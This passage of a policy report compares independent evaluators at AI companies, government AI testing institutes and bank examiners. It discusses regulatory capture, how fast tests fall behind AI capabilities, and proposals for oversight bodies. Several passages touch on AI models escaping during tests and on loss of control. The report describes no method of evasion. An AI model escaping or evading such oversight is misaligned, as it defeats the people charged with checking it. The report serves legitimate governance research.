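### The auditors in the White House accord

In the September accord, companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The December 31 deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

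Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and can interpret the requirement loosely. OpenAI has presented its four pilots as fulfilling its commitment, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If that is right, a few months of limited access might be enough to comply.

Independence also means different things in different arrangements. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI and would benefit if they used more of it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

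Goodfire's position is awkward too, because the main audience for its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Financial auditing has a similar problem, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. After Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. Standards for AI evaluators are still mainly voluntary.

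### How resident bank examiners work

Government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks. Most come from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks). They can demand any record and question any employee. They read internal risk reports, attend meetings with managers, and examine parts of the business in depth, such as lending or trading.

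When examiners find a fault, they send the bank a formal finding with a deadline for fixing it. The supervisor can then lower the bank's rating, which may prevent it from buying other firms. The supervisor can also negotiate a written agreement, order the bank to stop a practice, impose a fine or remove an executive.

The arrangements at AI companies differ from this on almost every point.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at large US banks |
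|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors; Anthropic supplies free computing | Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing and workspace | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who chooses the evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | The supervisory agency |
| What the public can read | Reports, after redactions | A report on released models, after redactions | Very little, unless the agency takes formal action |
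| Who can end it | Either side | It ends after six weeks unless both agree to continue | In practice, only legislators |

Who pays for oversight matters less here than whether the company can withdraw something the evaluator needs. Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but they cannot withhold the fees if they dislike a finding. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access.

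### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage. Capture can be much less deliberate when examiners work inside a bank. They see its managers every day, depend on them for information and learn to think about risk through the bank's own models. Some also hope to work there later.

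After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study how it supervised banks. He found that examiners deferred too much to banks and did not follow up on problems forcefully. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

In an earlier and more blatant case, the government's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there in 2002. Senate investigators later concluded that he had become more of an advocate for the bank than an examiner, even though its controls against money laundering had serious failings. Congress then made senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they had supervised, in the same 2004 act that created the Director of National Intelligence.

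Agencies also rotate their lead examiners, typically every five years. Rotation limits friendships with bank staff, but it also removes people who have learned how a complicated bank works. McChrystal's task force benefited from keeping the same people for years, which suggests that this loss can be serious.

Examiners can also miss warnings. In 2012, traders in one of JPMorgan Chase's offices lost more than $6 billion. The Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at the bank that year, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic. The bank had left important information out of its reports, but Senate investigators found that the examiners had also overlooked warnings in the reports they did receive.

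AI evaluators are probably more exposed to social pressure than to financial pressure. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The essay is from September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the new terms did not change evaluators' social ties. In a field this small, it would be hard to find qualified people with no such ties.

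One protection against capture is to let outsiders check the evaluators' reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies. A November report from METR, where Cotra works, shows that this can be difficult. Its conclusions were awkward for Anthropic, which is some reason to think METR was not captured, but readers could not check most of the best evidence behind them.

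### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California served technology start-ups and their investors. These customers deposited so much money during the pandemic that the bank's assets tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on March 10.

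Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of how the Fed's supervisors had handled the bank. The review, published in April 2023, found that they had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses.

The Federal Reserve applies stricter supervision to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank passed that threshold in late 2020, and the Federal Reserve moved it to its large-bank supervisors in February 2021. But the new team did not issue its first full rating until August 2022. The stricter rules had long transition periods, and the bank would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

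In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings about the bank's plans for coping with a rapid loss of deposits. In May 2022, they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. They still rated its ability to meet withdrawals as satisfactory. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they made no formal finding on this until November 2022.

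When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors were still preparing a written agreement, begun the previous summer, to make it fix some of its faults. They were also planning to lower its rating for interest rate risk. The open findings resemble the recommendations of the 1990s that the intelligence agencies did not carry out, except that bank supervisors had the legal power to require changes.

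Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also found that supervision had become slow and cautious. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's post until 2021, denied that his policies had caused the failure. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had also shrunk by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

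The supervisors found faults and recorded them, but they kept to their usual procedures while the bank tripled in size in two years. Friendship with the bank explains little of this. It is close to adaptation failure in Zegart's sense, and anyone who supervises AI companies risks the same failure.

A 1991 law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, but it did not help at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank stayed above those levels until it failed, because accounting rules let it exclude most of its bond losses from its capital.

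The case is an imperfect test of embedding examiners because much of the evidence was in the bank's accounts, which could be reviewed without working in its offices. Still, it is strong evidence against assuming that someone will act once an expert has seen the problem.

### Access without authority

METR cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, so METR cannot check the company as a government supervisor checks a bank. Gyges is right, and Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore misleading if anyone takes it to cover enforcement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a milder version of the point, warning that embedding may not achieve much if findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

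Depending on companies for access may also make evaluators cautious. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report risks losing that access, and with it the chance to find a more serious problem later. Bank examiners face less of this pressure because they keep their access whatever they write.

But AI evaluators can publish their findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot do. Bank supervisors keep findings secret partly because depositors might panic, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers did not know that the bank had 31 open findings. An AI company has no depositors to start a run. When METR released its findings about Anthropic, AP (2026) reported them the same day, and NPR described calls for new rules on companies that use AI to build more powerful AI.

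Publication puts pressure on a company, but somebody with power still has to act on the information. METR already has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. It could advise the office on what to ask for when using its legal powers, although METR's confidentiality promises would prevent it from simply passing on what it sees inside Anthropic.

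## What the cases share, where they differ, and which structures they favor

The CIA, McChrystal's task force and the European AI Office have little in common, but the same four questions apply to all eight cases.

| Case | Did leaders see the threat? | What did they try to change? | What helped or hindered? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and FBI before September 11 | Yes at the top, less so below | New units, more money, orders to cooperate | Career incentives, separate offices and rivalry hindered | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did; most proposed reforms never began |
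| US reorganizations after 1941 and 2001 | Yes, after the attacks | New agencies, a Director above them, a reformed FBI | Disaster helped; departments that stood to lose power hindered | The agencies did; the Director's office lost nearly half its staff |
| Israeli military intelligence | No, in 1973 and again in 2023 | A dissent unit and rival research branches | Shared beliefs and Aman's dominance hindered | In name; the unit shrank to almost nothing |
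| Task force in Iraq | Yes, but slow to see the need for change | Joint teams, daily briefings, fast decisions | War, money, quick feedback and a long-serving commander helped | Partly; agencies began withdrawing people in 2008 |
| US center for testing AI | Hacking, yes; escapes during tests, apparently not | New tests, new names, White House control | Presidential orders helped; turnover and a tiny budget hindered | Too early to say |
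| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, from 2023 | A new body with faster hiring and better pay | Prime ministers helped; dependence on companies and Washington hindered | So far, under both main parties |
| European AI Office | Yes, in a law of 2024 | Legal powers over developers | The law helped; procedure and hiring rules hindered | Too early to say |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Yes | Access to staff, records and unreleased models | Companies' consent made it possible and limits it | Too early to say |

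Israel's leaders were the only ones who missed the threat altogether. Leaders in the other cases mostly knew about the threats they faced, so awareness explains little about which agencies adapted. The number of people who had to agree to a change explains more. McChrystal could reorganize a force he commanded, and Rishi Sunak could create an institute without asking Parliament. The founders of the Director's office needed votes from the Pentagon's allies in Congress, and the office got modest powers.

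Changes that need few people's consent are also easy to undo. McChrystal's arrangements with other agencies weakened when he left, and officials stopped the US center's reports without asking Congress.

### How much eight cases can prove

Anyone designing an oversight body faces at least seven choices, from whether to seek a statute to whether anyone must respond to its recommendations. Even if each choice had only two options, there would be 128 possible designs, and we have only eight cases. Helpful conditions also tend to occur together. McChrystal had several at once, and nobody knows how well he would have done with only some of them.

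The cases are dissimilar, and they overlap because the CIA and the FBI appear in two of them. We know most of the historical agencies through their disasters. No AI body has yet faced a comparable test, and the British institute's good record may partly be luck.

Eight cases can disprove a rule more easily than they can establish one. Israel's dissent unit alone shows that having a formal dissenter doesn't guarantee that leaders will listen, but the task force alone can't show that its methods usually work. The evidence on how long agencies survive is better because political scientists have counted hundreds of them.

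### Old agencies that resist change and young ones that can't

In a 1976 study, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that about 85 percent of the US federal agencies in his 1923 sample still existed in 1973. By contrast, Zegart notes, 31 percent of the American businesses operating in 1990 were gone four years later.

Kaufman's sample overrepresented surviving agencies because it left out any created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 percent, though the article gives 62. Some agencies lasted only a short time. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Council on Economic Policy began in 1973, and another board absorbed it a year later.

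When many of these agencies closed, another body took over their work. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. So Kaufman was partly right, because the government seldom gives up a task, even though it often abolishes the organization that performs it.

Lewis also estimated what affected an agency's risk of ending in a given year. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. The risk rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. In January 2025, all three factors raised the US center's risk. The center survived by Lewis's definition, under which a change of name alone doesn't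 end an agency.

Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organizations die and was surprised to find the highest average rate in the US federal government, ahead of private firms. Many agencies therefore have reason to fear closure, which weakens Zegart's explanation that they adapt badly partly because their survival is not at risk. But that fear may not encourage them to adapt early.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, tracked 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011 and recorded every change in their official missions. Overall, mission changes made no clear difference to survival. But when an agency changed its mission a year or two before a new law affected it, its risk of ending was four to seven times as high. Agencies that changed their missions within two years after such a law had a lower risk than usual.

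An agency that already expects trouble may change its mission early to try to save itself, so foresight may not be what puts it in danger. Such early changes were also rare, so a few agencies could account for much of the result. An agency can also survive for decades while doing its job badly. Still, if the finding is right, an agency head who wants the agency to survive should wait for orders to change its mission, which is a bad way to keep up with AI.

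The cases include two different kinds of failure. The FBI before 2001 had more than ninety years of habits, and a director could give orders without changing it much. An agency that old needs someone with the power to force change. The US center has few habits and little protection, so almost any senior official who takes an interest can change it. A young agency like this needs protection from people who would change it carelessly.

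In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026), who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, draws a similar distinction, arguing that new government bodies are politically fragile and that entrenched ones are nearly impossible to reform. This makes legal protection an awkward remedy, because a law that protects a body while it is new will still protect it decades later, when it is entrenched.

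### How far a slow test falls behind

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" to describe how safety and governance measures fall behind AI's fast-changing abilities. We can estimate this lag with a simple calculation.

Suppose an ability of AI models doubles every *d* months, and an oversight body needs *L* months to notice the change, get money, hire people and build a test. If it designs the test for the models that exist when it starts, the ability will have doubled *L*/*d* times by the time the test is ready, reaching 2^(*L*/*d*) times the level the test was designed for.

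If the doubling time is four months, a body with a one-year delay will set its test too low by a factor of 2^3, or 8. With a three-month delay, the factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Halving the delay reduces the error to its square root, so cutting the delay from twelve months to six would reduce the error from a factor of 8 to about 2.8.

Researchers often measure AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long those tasks take a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the group's original tests, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR now estimates that the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

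Estimates for hacking alone are similar. In February 2026, Britain's AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The table shows how many times too low a test would be at each of these rates.

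| Doubling time | 3-month delay | 12-month delay | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months (mostly software tasks, since 2023) | 1.6 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 4.7 months (hacking, February 2026 estimate) | 1.6 | 5.9 | 14 |
| 5.7 months (hacking, since 2024) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| 8 months (hacking, November 2025 estimate) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Governments can act quickly when they want to. The US hacking tests were ready about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that had alarmed officials. At 4.7 months per doubling, that delay produces an error of about a factor of 1.8. Any test that depends on staff the European AI Office hopes to hire in 2027 will probably take closer to a year.

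Running a test takes much less time than building one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation with existing tasks usually takes at least one to two weeks. But the tasks go out of date. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

A body can reduce the error by designing tests for the models it expects rather than the ones it has. Suppose that in November 2025 a tester had trusted the eight-month estimate and aimed a year ahead. The test would have been 2.8 times as hard as one built for the models of the day. If the ability in fact doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown 5.9 times over that year. The test would then be too easy by a factor of about 2.1, which is still a large error but much smaller than the factor of 5.9 for a test built for the November models.

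This doesn't mean that AI becomes six or seven times as dangerous in a year. METR's tasks are mostly tidy, self-contained and automatically scored, and METR finds that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. Real attacks are messier still. Harm also depends on who can use a model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves, and defenders can use the same models.

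Danger can also rise suddenly. Suppose the easiest way into a power grid would take an expert 40 hours. A model that improves from 5-hour tasks to 10-hour tasks may pose no new threat to the grid, while a later improvement from 20 hours to 40 could matter a great deal. The calculation is therefore useful for estimating how outdated a test is, but it doesn't estimate how much harm will follow.

### Statutes and closeness to leaders

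The US center's history is a good argument for creating an oversight body by statute, and Lewis's figures support that argument. But a statute doesn't always protect a body. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, was created by statute, and Congress still closed it in 1995 after Republicans won control. The Director of National Intelligence lost staff despite having a statute. The British institute has done well without one. Passing a law also gives opponents a chance to weaken the body, as the armed services did in 1947.

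Money seems to matter at least as much. Boin and colleagues found that agencies with budgets in the bottom quarter had more than three times the risk of ending. A statute and $10 million a year would make the US center harder to abolish, but it would still be easy to ignore.

The cases favor a short statute that protects the oversight body's existence, gives its head a fixed term and guarantees its right to publish its main findings, but leaves the tests and thresholds to its staff. The AI Act's exemption for testing, which the European Commission can't change on its own, shows the danger of putting too much in a law.

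Closeness to leaders also has a mixed record. It got the British institute's warning to the prime minister within a day. But Aman had direct access to Israel's leaders in 1973 and was wrong, and the CIA lost track of Khalid al-Mihdhar during a month of intense attention from senior leaders. Attentive leaders can speed up a response, but they can't correct a bad judgment they have no reason to doubt.

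Leaders can also interfere, as the White House did with the US center's director and public reports. METR answers to no such leader and could publish its doubts about Anthropic. Bank examiners are also independent, but they mostly lack the right to publish.

An oversight body could have direct access to the head of government and still be independent. Its independence depends mainly on who can dismiss its director. If the president can do so at any time, even a legal right to publish may be of little use, because a director who wants to keep the job will be careful about using it.

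### Access and hiring

The British institute went 17 days without new American models, which shows the risk of relying on voluntary access. The European Commission's formal demands for documents show the value of legal powers, but so far British testers have found more through cooperation than the Commission has publicly found with its powers. Even full access may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had it and still acted too late.

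Voluntary cooperation therefore works well as the normal arrangement, with a legal right to access held in reserve. Without that right, a company may refuse access just when the testers have the most reason to look.

The evidence for special hiring rules is more consistent. The British institute's flexible rules helped it compete with the European office for staff, while the FBI neglected its analysts before 2001 and ended up with many who were unqualified.

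These organizations differed in more than their hiring rules, since the British institute also had more money per technical employee and an early start. Hiring from AI companies also brings in people who have friends at the firms they test and may later work there. A waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners would help an AI testing body stay impartial, but it might also deter some of the specialists the body most needs.

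### One body or several

American intelligence agencies failed to share what they knew before September 11, which is a reason to combine their work in one organization. But creating the Department of Homeland Security appears to have done less good than narrower changes, such as a single terrorist watch list.

A second tester can also catch what the first one misses. If only the US center had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the companies might have released them with the weaknesses that the British institute found. But separate agencies can make the same mistake, as Aman and Shin Bet did about Hamas.

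The cases support having several testers, provided that they use different methods and that one of them is required to compare the results. Otherwise each tester may assume that another has dealt with a problem, as the Army and Navy commanders did in Hawaii in 1941. The United States now has several bodies involved in AI oversight, but it is not clear which of them is responsible for comparing results.

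### Review dates and required answers

Without regular reviews, a safeguard can decay before anyone notices. Israel's dissent unit dwindled this way, and the EU's computing threshold stayed the same for two years while AI changed enormously. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. After September 11, the US government based its emergency planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. The scenarios continued to shape the plans long after the threats had changed.

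Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public institutions review their AI rules every three or six months. They would also agree in advance that a new ability or a certain kind of incident automatically triggers stricter controls. Xavier has not tested the scheme, but three months seems about right as the interval for the tests themselves, because it is shorter than the doubling time at any of the current rates.

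The body's existence should come up for review much less often. Boin and colleagues found that a sunset clause, which sets a date or condition for an agency to end, multiplied its risk of ending by about two and a half. That is expected, since such a clause is meant to end the agency. But it is a poor way to keep a young body's methods up to date, because the staff would have to spend much of their time defending their jobs.

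A duty to answer recommendations might have helped in the 1990s, when officials took no action on most proposals for reforming intelligence. One precedent is the US transportation secretary's duty to reply in writing, within 90 days, to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Such a duty forces somebody to read each recommendation and explain any rejection, but still lets officials refuse a bad idea.

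Silicon Valley Bank failed with many of its examiners' findings still open, which shows the weakness of this approach. Replying takes little effort, and an agency can promise improvements for years. The most serious warnings could instead trigger an automatic precaution, of the kind that might have helped Israel's dissent unit. For example, a model's release could be delayed by two weeks unless a named official canceled the delay in writing. This would sometimes hold up a harmless model, so testers would need to trigger the delay sparingly.

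### An expanded US center

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is a mid-2025 plan for CAISI+, a much larger version of the US center. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, roughly seven to fifteen times the center's regular budget. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff under special hiring rules and have its own highly secure computers, so that it could examine a model's weights without making them easy to steal.

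The center's director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with authority to put warnings in the president's daily briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The power to call meetings may matter more than the briefing. President Bush received a briefing about bin Laden in August 2001, but it did not bring together the people who had the missing information.

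The plan deals well with the center's lack of money, staff and influence. It would give the center a five-year authorization from Congress, with a review by the Government Accountability Office after three. But at the latest British rate, hacking ability would double more than seven times in three years, so the center would have to revise its tests much sooner. The center would take at least 18 months to reach full capacity, and a test designed at the start and not updated would by then be about 14 times too low.

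The plan also leaves open whether the center should have a legal right to test models, proposing only that the White House study the question. It would bring the center closer to the president without guaranteeing that the center could publish its findings. These gaps were easier to overlook in 2025, before the White House stopped the center's reports and temporarily cut off British testers. A new version of the plan should probably address both gaps. Little of the plan has been carried out so far.

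### An endowed research institute

Wallsten wants to avoid government altogether. He proposes an independent institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. AI companies and foundations would give it a $250 million endowment that they could not take back. Donors would have no board seats and no veto over research. The institute would study how companies and countries compete over AI and which rules change their behavior, but it would not test models.

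The endowment is the best part of the plan, because neither a president nor an AI company could cut off the money. Because the University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, Wallsten would also keep the new body independent of any university. He would have the founders redesign or abandon the body if its work had not influenced a single important decision after five years, which is a clearer test of failure than most agencies have had.

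His model is the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. An endowment would give the new institute better protection than RAND had when the Pentagon held up Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor.

But the institute would do little to reduce adaptation lag. Wallsten expects its work to take a decade or more, and without access to models it would depend on what companies and testers chose to publish. Scholars who saw only the public version of Anthropic's August report, for example, could have based a careful theory on the wrong figure for how much AI was speeding up research.

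Wallsten also overstates how badly government institutes have done. He writes that the US institute was "dismantled" and that the British one "suffered a similar fate." But the American testers kept working after their institute was renamed, and the British institute has since grown. The institute he proposes could usefully check whether oversight works, but it couldn't replace the people who test models.

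### Planning for crises without predicting them

Mengesha and colleagues start from the difficulty of predicting AI. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and prepare for those at the top of the list. Influenza led Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, and planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The alternative is to identify what a government would need to do in many different crises and prepare the abilities useful in most of them.

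The method has three steps:

1. **Collect varied scenarios.** The researchers considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. This gives up to eight combinations for each kind of crisis.
2. **Rate the government's abilities.** They listed 65, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether an ability is relevant, whether a government could use it without preparation and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects.
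3. **Choose a rule for setting priorities.** A cautious government might prefer abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. Another might pay for those that matter only in the very worst cases.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 abilities, with at most two raters for each. All but one of the 13 mostly needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government that lacked even one might fail. The ability to coordinate institutions and work with other countries came near the top under most of the ranking rules. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as illustrative, which is wise given how few ratings they have.

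Even so, the method fits the historical cases better than either of the other proposals. Israeli officers debated whether Hamas intended to invade and decided that it didn't. A planner using this method would have asked who would defend the border villages if Hamas invaded, and would have found very few soldiers there. The officers could have considered that question while still believing that no invasion was coming. The pilot also suggests deciding now which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, a first step that would take few resources.

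The method can't make anyone act on the answer. It doesn't specify when a government should start paying for an ability it lacks, and the scenarios will go out of date unless somebody revises them. Britain already assesses its general ability to respond to emergencies, which makes it a natural place to try the method. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, it hasn't yet given any department the job of doing this for AI.
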